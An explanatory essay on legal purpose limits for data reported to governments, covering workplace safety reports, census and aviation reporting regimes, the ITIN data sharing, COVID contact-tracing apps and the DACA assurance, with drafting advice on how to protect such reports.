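# Purpose limitation for data reported to government: how legal use limits are written, kept and eroded

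## What a use limit is and why reporting regimes have one

Purpose limitation is the principle that whoever collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for incompatible ones. It matters a great deal in government because people often have little choice about handing the data over. A reporting regime is a legal scheme under which people or firms give information to a government body, either by duty or voluntarily. Examples of such information include tax returns, census forms, notices of disease and accident reports. The law behind a regime, or a promise officials make alongside it, often restricts what officials may do with the information. "Use limit" is a loose name for any such restriction.

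The loose name causes trouble in ordinary cases like this one. A factory hoist drops its load with nobody underneath. Regulations require the firm to report the near miss, so its safety manager tells the safety agency what failed and that the firm had put off servicing the hoist. A year later a second load falls and the agency prosecutes, and the prosecutor's papers include the manager's report.

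The case is invented, but British law answers it fairly clearly. Section 28 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, headed *Restrictions on disclosure of information* (2014 text), forbids anyone to disclose information that a firm supplied under a statutory requirement unless the firm consents. It makes an exception for "any legal proceedings". Section 28 therefore would not stop the prosecutor, although the law does keep such reports confidential, as the manager may well have heard.

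### Use, disclosure and evidence

A disclosure restriction limits whom the holder may give data to, but does not by itself limit what the holder does with the data. A use restriction limits what a holder may do with data it lawfully has. An evidentiary bar forbids a court to admit a report as evidence, and sometimes also forbids the parties to seek it. The table applies a simple version of each to the hoist report, and assumes that the use restriction lets the agency use the report only to analyse hazards.

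| Event | Disclosure restriction | Use restriction | Evidentiary bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency gives the report to a newspaper | Stops it | Stops it if publishing counts as a use | Lets it through |
| The agency's lawyers read the report to decide whether to prosecute | Lets it through | Stops it | Lets it through |
| The agency's prosecutor offers the report in court | Lets it through if, like section 28, it excepts legal proceedings | Stops it | Stops it |
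| An inspector reads the report, visits the factory and finds the fault for herself | Lets it through | Stops it only if the rule covers leads | Lets it through unless the bar covers leads |
| An injured worker's lawyer offers the firm's own copy in a civil claim | Lets it through | Lets it through, since the rule binds the agency | Stops it if the bar covers civil claims |

The inspector's visit is an example of derivative use, which means using protected data as a lead to other evidence or to build a product such as a statistic or a trained model. A bar on using the report as evidence may do little to protect a firm if the inspector can learn from the report exactly where to look.

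Section 28(5) also restricts how a report may be used, but it binds the people who receive the report under the section's exceptions. It does little to restrain the regulator that first received it. Even a colleague inside the regulator who gets the report under an exception may use it for any of the regulator's purposes, including prosecution.

### What each side gives

Reporting regimes depend on firms giving frank accounts in return for limits on how those accounts are used. A near miss leaves no casualty, no hospital record and often no witness outside the firm, so the agency depends on the firm's own account. The firm knows that a frank account could cost it money. Croner's *Building Materials Manufacturer Fined £633,300 After Worker's Legs Crushed Between Metal Frames* (2026) lists ignored near-miss reports among the failings behind the fine. That case involved an injury, so it is only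 partly comparable to the hoist, but a cautious lawyer could easily conclude from it that putting near misses in writing is risky.

Even when reporting is compulsory, an agency still needs to offer limits on use in return for full reports, because the firm decides how much to put in the document it files. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made this argument in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, about a census that residents had to answer or be fined. The Court reasoned that accurate statistics depend on people trusting the state to shield their answers, and that distrust would in time make them less willing to cooperate. This argument rests on incentives, and its strength will vary from one regime to another.

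In *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) saw nothing inherently unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, but it wanted both parties to help set the terms. A firm with a duty to report rarely helps set them, because they are already in the statute before a reportable event such as a hoist failure occurs. The legislature can also change them after the firm has reported.

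The firm also cannot expect the regulator to disclose nothing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reminds its staff in *General principles* that improper disclosure does harm, but that the law may require them to give employers, employees and the public information that protects their safety. Section 28 itself requires inspectors to give workers factual information about the premises where they work when the workers need it to stay adequately informed.

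### Six questions for any limit

A limit that leaves one of the following questions open usually has a gap there. Section 28 supplies most of the illustrations.

1. Which data does it cover? The main ban in section 28 covers information that a firm supplies because a safety law or an official demand under the Act requires it. A near miss that the manager reports purely out of conscience falls outside that definition, so the more public-spirited report gets the weaker protection.

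2. Which uses does it allow? Many statutes answer with a permitted-use list, the purposes that the statute names as allowed. The list is closed if it permits nothing else and open if it ends in a general clause. Under section 28 a police officer may use the report only for police purposes connected with safety law, public health, public safety or the safety of the State. A government department, on the natural reading, may use it for any purpose of that department.

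3. Which recipients may have it? Onward transfer means passing data from the body that collected it to another body. Section 28 allows transfer to government departments, enforcing authorities, local authority officers, water companies and the police, among others. A drafter also has to decide whether the limit travels with the data. For personal census data the Federal Constitutional Court required the receiving authority to protect it as well as the statistical office did.

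4. For how long? Section 28 sets no date for destroying the report. The German Court, by contrast, insisted that the census law provide for deleting names, addresses and identification numbers as soon as possible.

5. Who may change it? Parliament enacted section 28, but it was a statutory order that added a further exception from January 2005, for public authorities subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Before that change, as XpertHR's *The disclosure of information* explained, the regulator could not cite the public interest as a reason for release. The order also left the new exception outside subsection (5), so section 28 puts no limit on what someone who obtains the report by that route does with it. A legislature can instead add a deeming provision, a clause that gives something a legal status whatever the facts, for instance by treating a new use as compatible with the old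 purpose. An assurance, which is an official promise about use that is not itself enacted law, is easier still to alter, and the agency writes its own exceptions. HSE's privacy statement promises not to use personal details for any other purpose without consent, and then excepts its regulatory obligations and the prevention or investigation of crime or fraud.

6. What follows a breach? In *Information which may be disclosed*, HSE warns its staff that releasing information that identifies a person or place, outside the permitted circumstances, is a criminal offence for which they can go to prison.

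### Where the principle comes from

The HEW committee began work in 1972, when government departments were moving their paper files onto computers. By its own account, most of its members probably felt no urgency about the subject at first, but they changed their minds as they heard from more than 100 witnesses. In July 1973 the committee proposed a federal code of fair information practice with five principles. The third principle, purpose limitation, is that a person must have a way to prevent information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without his consent. The other four are that no system of personal records should be secret, that people should be able to find out what information a record contains about them and how the holder uses it, that they should be able to correct it, and that record keepers should make sure the data is reliable and guard against misuse. The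 committee wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies to enforce the code, and a law to protect identifiable research and statistical data from compulsory disclosure.

Congress passed the Privacy Act the following year, and *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the HEW report among the more significant influences on it. A summary in Creative Computing (1976) explained that federal agencies now had to tell people what legal authority they had for requesting information, whether an answer was compulsory, and how they would use the information. The Act also exposed agencies to civil suits for damage from wilful or intentional violations (EDP Analyzer, 1976). However, it lets an agency disclose information without the individual's consent as a "routine use" if the agency has published notice and the disclosure is compatible with the purpose of collection.

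In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court went further by deriving purpose limitation from the constitution. The census law let municipalities correct their civil registers with census answers. It also let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to ministries and other bodies for their official functions, and to municipalities for planning. The Court declared all of these provisions void. It reasoned that the kind of data matters less than what the state can do with it, so no personal data is insignificant under automatic processing. The Court therefore held that a legislature that compels people to supply personal data must specify the purposes precisely and prohibit other uses, including when one agency assists another.

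The Court relaxed this rule for statistics because nobody can list in advance every use a census will have, so strict purpose limitation would defeat the point of taking one. The state must instead keep the data strictly confidential and anonymise it early.

The census law's drafters had expected distrust and had forbidden officials to use the register comparison as a basis for measures against respondents. The Court held that this ban was not enough, because registration offices had their own duties to share data and respondents could not foresee which authorities would receive their answers or what they would do with them. A firm whose only protection is a ban on using its report as evidence is in much the same position.

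The best-known modern version of purpose limitation is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law since 2018. Organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them, though the regulation treats research reuse with safeguards as compatible. The United Kingdom kept the rule after leaving the Union and has since amended its wording. Where no special provision settles the matter, the holder applies a compatibility test, judging case by case whether a new use fits the original purpose. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, lists factors to consider in *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, including the link between the two purposes, what the person would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, the possible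 consequences and the safeguards. Its example of a clear failure is a doctor who gives the patient list to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that the agency can offer holidays to recovering patients.

These rules differ on who decides whether to allow a new use. HEW's committee gave the decision to the individual and the German Court gave it to the legislature, while the GDPR's compatibility test leaves the first judgement to the body that wants to reuse the data. All of these rules protect people, but a report about a badly serviced hoist is mostly information about a machine and a company. A firm that wants the report protected has to look for that protection in the safety statute.

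### Function creep

Use limits can erode without anyone openly breaking them. This is usually called function creep, the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. His paper *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

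The key phrase in that definition is "imperceptibly transformative". Suppose the safety agency first uses near-miss reports to write hazard bulletins, then to choose which factories to visit, then to rank firms by risk, and finally to pick targets for prosecution. Each step looks like a modest extension of the one before, but by the end a system for learning from accidents is being used to decide whom to prosecute. Koops argues that people who call this creep are pointing out that what looked like steady growth was a change of kind, and are demanding the discussion that nobody held at the time. So an amendment that a parliament debates openly, and passes knowing what it does, is hard to describe as function creep, however much the people who report the data dislike it.

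An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, argues against treating creep as an exception. It describes the capacity to take on new functions as a core feature of algorithmic systems, and repurposing as how they normally operate. The two views are compatible in practice. If reuse is normal, a drafter should expect it from the day the database opens.

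### The case for secondary use

Secondary use is any use of data for a purpose other than the one for which the agency collected it, and much of it is worthwhile. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary who received the HEW report, said so in its foreword. His department was trying to remove ineligible claims and overpayments from the welfare rolls, which meant more centralised records. He also complained that fragmented services treated a family's problems as if they were unrelated. But he called such record keeping a double-edged sword.

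The argument for reusing reported data is hard to resist when lives are at risk. Suppose a firm reports that a hoist failed because of a defective brake that forty other factories use. If the agency could not warn them, it would be keeping its promise to one firm at the risk of other people's lives. UK law now treats several such reuses of personal data as compatible with the original purpose. The ICO's list of these includes emergencies, protecting someone's vital interests and safeguarding vulnerable people. It also includes crime and taxation, where the reuse may harm whoever reported the data.

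Research is easier to accommodate, since researchers seldom care who a respondent is. The German Court upheld the census law's only provision for transferring data for scientific use. The provision withheld names and addresses and allowed only public officials and people of equivalent status to receive the data.

A use limit can also mean that firms have to report the same data twice. When Parliament created the safety regulator in 1974, the government already held basic facts about businesses under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which restricted their disclosure. Section 27(2) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* spared firms another form by lifting the restriction for a short list of items that the regulator could receive: firms' names and addresses, the nature of their activities and the numbers of people who worked for them.

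Reusing existing data is not always less intrusive than collecting new data. In theory, the German government could have assembled the census answers from existing registers instead of holding the census. The Federal Constitutional Court did not accept this as a less intrusive alternative, because matching records to particular people would have required technical and legal means that would have made personality profiles possible.

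An agency that foresees a second use can often declare it at the start. *Purpose Matters*, guidance from New Zealand's Digital.govt.nz, accepts several purposes for one collection if the agency genuinely intends each one when it collects the data. It rejects vague catch-all purposes added in case the agency wants them later. Some reuse is authorised by statute, such as the Ministry of Social Development's use of social housing data for its social security work. Under the guidance, the ministry should still be clear about the new purpose before it relies on the provision.

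## Deciding how much protection a report needs

A limit stops an agency from using information in ways it otherwise could, so a drafter needs to know what the limit gains in return. If people would report just as often and as frankly without it, the limit is a net loss. The evidence on whether limits affect reporting comes mainly from aviation, survey research and, since 2025, American tax preparers.

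### Danish aviation

In the 1990s, Danish law did not protect pilots who reported things that went wrong in flight. The press could obtain the reports on request and prosecutors could act on them, according to the Danish aviation authority's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the authority to reveal what some reports contained. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007), a talk by Henning Christensen, then one of the authority's directors.

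The Danish parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and stopped them prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), someone who reports within 72 hours is exempt from criminal and disciplinary penalties, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Someone who fails to report can be fined.

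Over the first two years, pilots' reports ran more than 75% above the old level. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives 980 reports from air traffic control in the first year, against 15 the year before. That comparison overstates the law's effect, because controllers now had to report many kinds of event that they had not reported before. A fairer comparison counts only losses of separation, where two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of those, against 15 the previous year, roughly a threefold rise.

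Even the threefold rise in reports does not show that confidentiality works, because the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity were all introduced at the same time. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically and set up a new investigation department that replied to everyone who reported. Any of these changes could have increased the number of reports.

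The number of reports can also change when the number of events does not. Reported runway incursions by Danish private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, after a safety campaign. Christensen treats this as an improvement, and it may well be, but reports would also have fallen if private pilots had grown tired of filing them. However, total reports across all categories averaged about 3,700 a year over the first five years, close to the 3,617 in 2002, so there is no sign of a general decline in reporting.

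The fall after 1997 is probably better evidence about secrecy than the rise after 2001, because the duty to report had not changed. But it is one episode in one small country, and accident investigators stopped passing supplementary information to the authority at about the same time. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes the same pattern elsewhere, with reporting dropping dramatically or stopping when court proceedings threaten to expose the contributors to a confidential system.

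### The European regulation and where its protection stops

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) extends a similar bargain to all EU member states. Pilots, controllers, engineers and ground handlers must report specified events within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the authority. People can report anything else they regard as a hazard through a voluntary system.

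In return, Article 15 forbids governments and companies from using the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Article 16 forbids member states from bringing proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they know about only because someone reported them. It also forbids anyone from using a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the person who made it or anyone it mentions, and employers from penalising staff on the basis of what a reporter supplied.

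The protection has several edges:

- The ban on proceedings is "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so a prosecutor may still be able to act. Member states may extend the rule on disciplinary cases to civil and criminal ones, but they do not have to.
- The word "only" matters. If a radar recording or another witness would have revealed the breach anyway, the ban on proceedings does not apply.
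- Article 16 does not cover wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.
- Authorities remain free to take any action that safety requires. A pilot whose report reveals that she can no longer fly competently could presumably lose her licence, though not as a punishment.

How well reports are protected depends largely on whether prosecutors and aviation authorities agree in advance how to handle them, as Article 15 requires. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found some kind of arrangement in only seven member states. Each state must also name a body to which staff can complain if they are punished for reporting, but according to EU Monitor, the Commission identified 11 states that had not. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew whether their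 country had such a body.

Reports to the central European database still rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, faster than the growth in air traffic would predict. But the regulation had also widened the range of events that people had to report. Many member states do not separate voluntary from compulsory reports in their databases, so it is hard to tell whether the protection encouraged reports that a legal duty could not have produced. The European Commission also reached no firm conclusion on whether the regulation had reduced accidents.

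### Experiments with promises

Survey researchers can isolate the effect of a confidentiality promise by randomly assigning people different promises. In *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995), survey methodologist Eleanor Singer and her colleagues pooled these experiments. They found that stronger assurances improved response when the questions were about sensitive matters. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it held after controlling for other variables. They had expected stronger assurances to improve response in general, but found no support for this.

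One of Singer's own experiments suggests that a promise of confidentiality has its effect on the questions people skip most often. Few people skipped any question, even in a sensitive interview. The most skipped questions were all about behaviour rather than attitudes, and people promised absolute confidentiality skipped these less, in some cases by a statistically significant margin.

Dillman, Singer and Clark ran an experiment in which they sent census forms to 30,000 American households. Using the better of two confidentiality assurances made no significant difference to how many people completed the form, but telling people that the law required an answer significantly increased the number, even when the message appeared only on the envelope.

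These results are reasonably consistent with the Danish ones. A duty to respond gets people to return forms, while a promise matters mostly for answers that could hurt the person giving them. Such answers are rare on a census short form but make up nearly all of a controller's account of her own mistake, so the experiments may understate how much protection helps incident reporting, where the reporter can lose a career. However, they tested how strangers respond to the wording of a promise, and a controller is more likely to judge a promise by what happened to the last colleague who relied on it.

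### When people stop believing the promise

Immigrants without a Social Security number can file US taxes using an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), and about 3.8 million returns for 2022 included one, according to Brookings. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long assured these filers that it would not share their data with immigration enforcement. In April 2025 it agreed to share the data, and it passed on the details of about 47,000 people before courts intervened.

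Tax preparers with immigrant customers have reported losses in both filing seasons since. The figures vary a great deal.

| Preparer | Season | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| DAPA, Maryland | 2025 | 488 returns or extensions by 15 April, against 968 a year earlier |
| A firm in Milwaukee | 2025 | Down by more than half |
| A preparer in California | 2025 | Down 7% |
| Toro Taxes, Maryland | 2026 | More than 550 regular clients gone, about 15% |
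| A preparer in California's McFarland and Delano area | 2026 | About a third of clients lost |

The DAPA count comes from El Semanario (2026), the other 2025 figures from Latin Times, and those for 2026 from AllSides' *Drop in immigrant tax filings may cost government billions* (2026) and 23ABC's *Tax Season 2026* (2026). These are observed changes in business at particular firms only, and a missing client may have filed elsewhere or left the country. Other claims are forecasts, including the billions in lost revenue in the AllSides headline and the further fall that a Massachusetts nonprofit predicted in Axios's *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026). In February 2026, TaxProf Blog (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the effect would show up in federal receipts.

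The data sharing also coincided with a much harsher immigration policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made nearly five times as many arrests in Maryland, Virginia and Washington from January 2025 to early March 2026 as in all of 2024. The later period is a couple of months longer, which explains little of the difference. Someone who is afraid of arrest may avoid every government form, whatever the tax agency promises.

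An estimate from 2017 gives some idea of how much fear alone can reduce filing. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reported that, at the start of the first Trump administration, tax services in the San Francisco Bay Area estimated that about 20% fewer people were filing with ITINs. The IRS was still keeping its promise, and the law still barred it from sharing the data except in limited circumstances. A 15% fall in 2026 is therefore not good evidence of what the data sharing did by itself. In 2025, too, most of the filing season was over before the agency signed the agreement. People who filed before then were reacting to doubts about the promise, after press reports in March that a deal was close.

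A legal limit on data use protects reporting only as far as people trust it, and events outside the statute can destroy that trust. The size of the effect is unknown.

### What protection costs

Protection can keep information from the people who need it to prevent accidents. Under the European directive that preceded the 2014 regulation, the shared database held only de-identified reports, so national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency could not see crucial details. The system also protected data too little, and some governments withheld it because they feared that others would use it for commercial comparisons. The 2014 regulation gave safety authorities full access but restricted how they could use it, which addressed both problems better than hiding the details from everyone.

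Keeping the reporter's identity secret has a similar drawback. Britain's aviation regulator warned people that reporting in confidence might hinder an effective investigation, but said it would rather have a confidential report than none. NASA accepts a similar drawback by removing names from reports to the American aviation reporting system it runs.

Protection can also deny evidence to people who have been hurt. Suppose the second hoist load in the earlier example had crushed a worker's foot. The manager's report of the first failure would be the best proof that the firm knew about the fault. A bar that covers civil claims would take that proof away from the worker to protect a firm that had a year to fix the hoist. Article 15 of the European regulation raises a similar problem for an injured passenger, because on its face it forbids authorities and airlines to release occurrence information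 to establish liability.

A firm or person may also report in order to gain immunity. Danish law openly invites this. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps her immunity by reporting it too. That is tolerable in air traffic control, where a second account of a near collision is useful and the law excludes accidents and gross negligence. It would be much less tolerable if a company could file a report the night before an inspection and protect itself against everything the inspector was about to find. The European wording prevents this for individuals by protecting only what the authority would not otherwise have known, and a statute that protects companies needs the same condition.

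Exceptions for serious misconduct reduce all these drawbacks, and they may deter few honest reporters. The psychologist James Reason, in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, estimated that aviation organisations judge only about 10% of contributing actions culpable. But a drafter can set the threshold for an exception too low. New Zealand's aviation authority applied a standard of recklessness when deciding whether to use a report for enforcement, while its statute still made carelessness an offence. The authority believed this was why many in the industry hesitated to report.

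### Matching the protection to the report

The most useful question is whether the agency would have learned of the event without the report. Barring a prosecutor from using a report takes nothing from her if the firm would never have written it without the bar, but if the firm would have reported anyway, the bar gives up a case for no benefit.

Suppose, for example, that factories have 100 near misses a year and report 20 of them without protection and 60 with it. With protection, the agency gains 40 reports but can no longer use the 20 it would have received anyway against the firms that filed them. Now suppose 100 workers lose a limb. The agency will learn of nearly all these cases from hospitals, colleagues and the workers themselves, so protection might raise the number of reports from 95 to 97. The agency would gain 2 reports and lose the chance to use 95 against the firms that filed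 them.

The agency also has to decide what it wants the reports for. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) found that the precise goal of reporting security incidents involving AI agents remains undefined. The goal might be to reproduce what happened, assess liability or supply evidence for legal proceedings. A reporter who expects her report to be used as evidence will write it with a lawyer's help.

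| Kind of report | Would the agency find out anyway? | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report of a near miss | Rarely | Use for safety only, with limits on leads as well as on evidence; secrecy for names; exceptions for wilful or reckless conduct |
| Compulsory report of a near miss | Sometimes, from an inspection or another witness | No punishment for inadvertent breaches known only from the report; freedom to order repairs or retraining |
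| Compulsory report of serious harm | Nearly always | Ordinary confidentiality; the facts open to enforcers and to injured people |

If a hoist crushes a worker's foot, the agency will hear about the injury from the hospital, but it may never hear why the firm put off servicing the hoist. A drafter can therefore split the report in two. The record of what happened, when and to whom stays available for any lawful purpose, and a separate account of the causes, written by the people involved, gets stronger protection.

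Section 28 of Britain's 1974 Act is nearly the opposite of the table, because its main ban doesn't cover volunteered reports. Anyone who uses it as a model should first extend the ban to cover them.

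## Choosing between a statute, a rule, an agreement and an assurance

After deciding how much protection a report needs, a drafter has to choose which document to put the limit in. That choice largely determines how easily a later government can drop the limit. An agency could put the same sentence, "we use these reports only to prevent accidents", in a regulation, an agreement with another agency or a page on its website, or ask the legislature to put it in a statute. The table ranks these options from hardest to easiest to change. Its entries on rules and assurances describe US federal law.

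| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast, and with what notice | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Whoever can amend it, often by a special majority, or a court that reads it differently | Usually years, in public | People whose rights the state infringes, even if a statute authorised it |
| Statute | The legislature | Days to years, normally after public debate | Prosecutors, a regulator or the people affected, depending on the statute |
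| Binding rule | The agency, within its statute | Often a year or so, after the agency publishes a proposal and takes comments | People whom a change harms, if the agency skipped those steps or failed to justify it |
| Agreement between agencies | The agencies that signed it | As fast as they can sign, often without public notice | Rarely the people whose data it covers, since they are not parties |
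| Assurance in a policy or a minister's speech | The agency or the minister | Immediately, without notice | People whom a change harms, if the agency failed to justify it |
| Website statement | Whoever edits the page | Immediately, and perhaps without anyone noticing | The same people, if a court accepts that the page is official policy |

Only a constitutional limit binds the legislature. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on such a limit to strike down parts of a census law. Few drafters can set constitutional limits, so in practice the choice starts with a statute. A legislature can lift a statutory limit, as the US Congress did with census secrecy during the Second World War, but it normally has to do so in public.

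The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit explained in *Casa de Maryland v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019) that a binding rule has the force of law, so an agency must normally give notice and take comments before it creates, amends or repeals one. A general statement of policy leaves officials free to decide individual cases, and the agency can issue or withdraw it quickly because it can skip those steps.

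An agreement between agencies can loosen a limit as easily as tighten it. The IRS's 2025 agreement with immigration enforcement loosened one.

### TraceTogether

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Users ran a phone app or carried a token that recorded other devices nearby. In reply to a Facebook comment in June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said that only authorised contact tracers would use the data, according to the news site Mothership (2021). In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition member complained that several other ministers had given similar blanket assurances.

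On 4 January 2021, however, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament in his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) empowered the police to obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data. The police had already used it in a murder case, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke". On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised a law, in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021).

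The police had not broken the law, because their power to demand data came from a statute, which a minister's reply on Facebook could not repeal.

The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) had its first reading on 1 February and passed the next day. It allows public agencies to use personal contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, but lets the police obtain the data for seven categories of serious offence: offences involving dangerous weapons or explosives, terrorism, killings and life-threatening injuries, drug offences that carry the death penalty, escapes from custody that put others in imminent danger, kidnapping, and serious sexual assault.

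This was a large concession to the police compared with the original promise, but it restricted them more than the law as it stood in January, which let them demand the data for any criminal investigation. The Bill applies despite any other written law. An official who misuses the data faces up to two years in prison, and anyone who receives an order outside the seven categories can lawfully refuse it. However, the Bill gives the people whose contacts are recorded no right to claim damages.

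The law's rules for later changes are worth copying. A minister can quickly extend its protection to more contact-tracing systems, but only Parliament, by passing a new Act, can add to the list of offences for which the police may access the data.

### Australia's two apps

Australia had closed the same gap for its national app, COVIDSafe, in May 2020. When the government launched the app that April, it relied on an interim determination under the Biosecurity Act, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The bill to replace the determination passed the Senate two days after the government introduced it, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe privacy protections now locked in law*.

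Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose app data except for contact tracing and a few supporting purposes. Police could use the data only to investigate breaches of the Act's rules. Section 94ZD overrode any Australian law that would otherwise have permitted what these rules prohibited, unless a later Act expressly stated that it applied despite the prohibition. With a clause like this, drafters don't have to remember every police power that might conflict with the limits, so an oversight like Balakrishnan's matters less.

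Any breach of the Act counted as an interference with privacy, so users could complain to the federal privacy regulator, which could investigate. The Act barred police and intelligence agencies from running the database and made it a crime for employers and shops to require people to use the COVIDSafe app. Once the health minister determined that the app was no longer needed, officials had to delete all the data in the central store. The repeal of the whole scheme took effect on 14 November 2022.

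But the Act protected only COVIDSafe data. Western Australia had its own check-in app, SafeWA, and registering on entry to venues became mandatory in December 2020. The scholarly article *When Trust Fails Purpose* reports that the state assured the public it would use the records only for contact tracing. Police nevertheless served two notices on the health department and obtained records for investigations into a murder and an attempted murder, according to The Armidale Express' *WA police accessed contact tracing data*. The notices were lawful. The state government asked the police to stop, but they refused, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

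The state then had to legislate. Western Australia's *Protection of Information* Act (2021) was stricter than Singapore's law and made no exception for murder. Police could use check-in records only to investigate breaches of the contact-tracing rules, and courts could not admit the records in any other case. Misuse carried up to three years in prison. The Act covered records going back to 5 December 2020, but section 11(2) let the police go on using any records they had already obtained under an order to produce them.

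An agency that plans to promise confidentiality should therefore find out who else has the power to demand the data. Suppose the safety agency tells factories that it will use near-miss reports only to write hazard bulletins. If the police can obtain documents from any public body by serving a notice, the agency can't guarantee that the reports won't be used for anything else.

### Why American courts rarely enforce a promise

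Someone who relied on a promise the government broke might ask a court to enforce it under equitable estoppel, which prevents a party from going back on a statement that someone else reasonably relied on to their detriment. The doctrine works against private parties, but hardly ever against the US government.

The leading case concerned Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight. He drew a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. When he asked the Navy how much he could earn from driving a school bus, a specialist told him a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date official form. He worked overtime in 1986, went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

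In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order the government to pay Richmond, who had relied on an official's wrong advice. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as a statute authorises, and the statute specifically denied him these payments. If estoppel could override that rule, officials could commit public money by giving wrong advice. The Court also feared endless litigation and thought that agencies might respond by giving the public less information.

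The Supreme Court observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed, but it left open whether such a claim could ever succeed. According to the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual*, now archived, no Supreme Court decision has upheld such a claim.

Richmond's case doesn't quite settle whether a person can hold an agency to a promise about data. Someone who wants a report kept secret isn't asking for money, and keeping the promise breaks no statute if the law lets the agency choose whether to share the report. But the person must still meet the lower courts' requirements. The Fourth Circuit allows estoppel, "if ever", only where officials have committed "affirmative misconduct". The person must also have reasonably relied on the promise.

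### The DACA assurance

The Fourth Circuit applied this standard to Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a policy the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced in June 2012. DACA offered certain immigrants who had come to the United States as children permission to work and a renewable two-year reprieve from deportation. Applicants had to undergo biometric screening and supply extensive personal information. DHS told them it would protect this information from disclosure for immigration enforcement unless they met its criteria for deportation proceedings or referral to ICE. It also warned them that it could change this disclosure policy "at any time without notice" and that the policy gave them no enforceable right.

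In September 2017 the first Trump administration rescinded DACA and reworded the assurance. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues guidelines* records the change. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that handles applications, no longer promised to protect the information. It promised only not to provide it "proactively" to enforcement agencies, so an official could still hand over a file whenever ICE asked for it. The assurance kept its exception for people who met the criteria for deportation proceedings. USCIS's own guidance set those criteria, so the agency could widen the exception by changing the guidance, without rewording the assurance.

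A federal judge in Maryland ruled that estoppel bound DHS to the 2012 terms, but the Fourth Circuit reversed him in 2019. It reasoned that, given the warnings, applicants could not reasonably have believed the government would never use their information for immigration enforcement.

The applicants won on a different ground. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires an agency that changes a policy to give good reasons and to consider the people who relied on the old one. DHS had identified no statute that DACA violated, and its memo did not mention the hundreds of thousands of people who had organised their lives around the policy. The court set the rescission aside, which also restored the 2012 information policy. It declined to decide whether the 2017 information policy breached the Fifth Amendment, because courts normally avoid constitutional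 questions when they can settle a case on other grounds. One judge dissented, arguing that the Act did not let courts review this kind of enforcement decision.

After the Supreme Court ruled on DACA in another case, the Maryland court ordered DHS in July 2020 to restore the policy as it stood before September 2017, according to LexisNexis' *Maryland Court Restores DACA Status Quo!* (2020). Such a ruling forces an agency to explain its decision, but DHS could probably have withdrawn the assurance lawfully with a better-reasoned memo.

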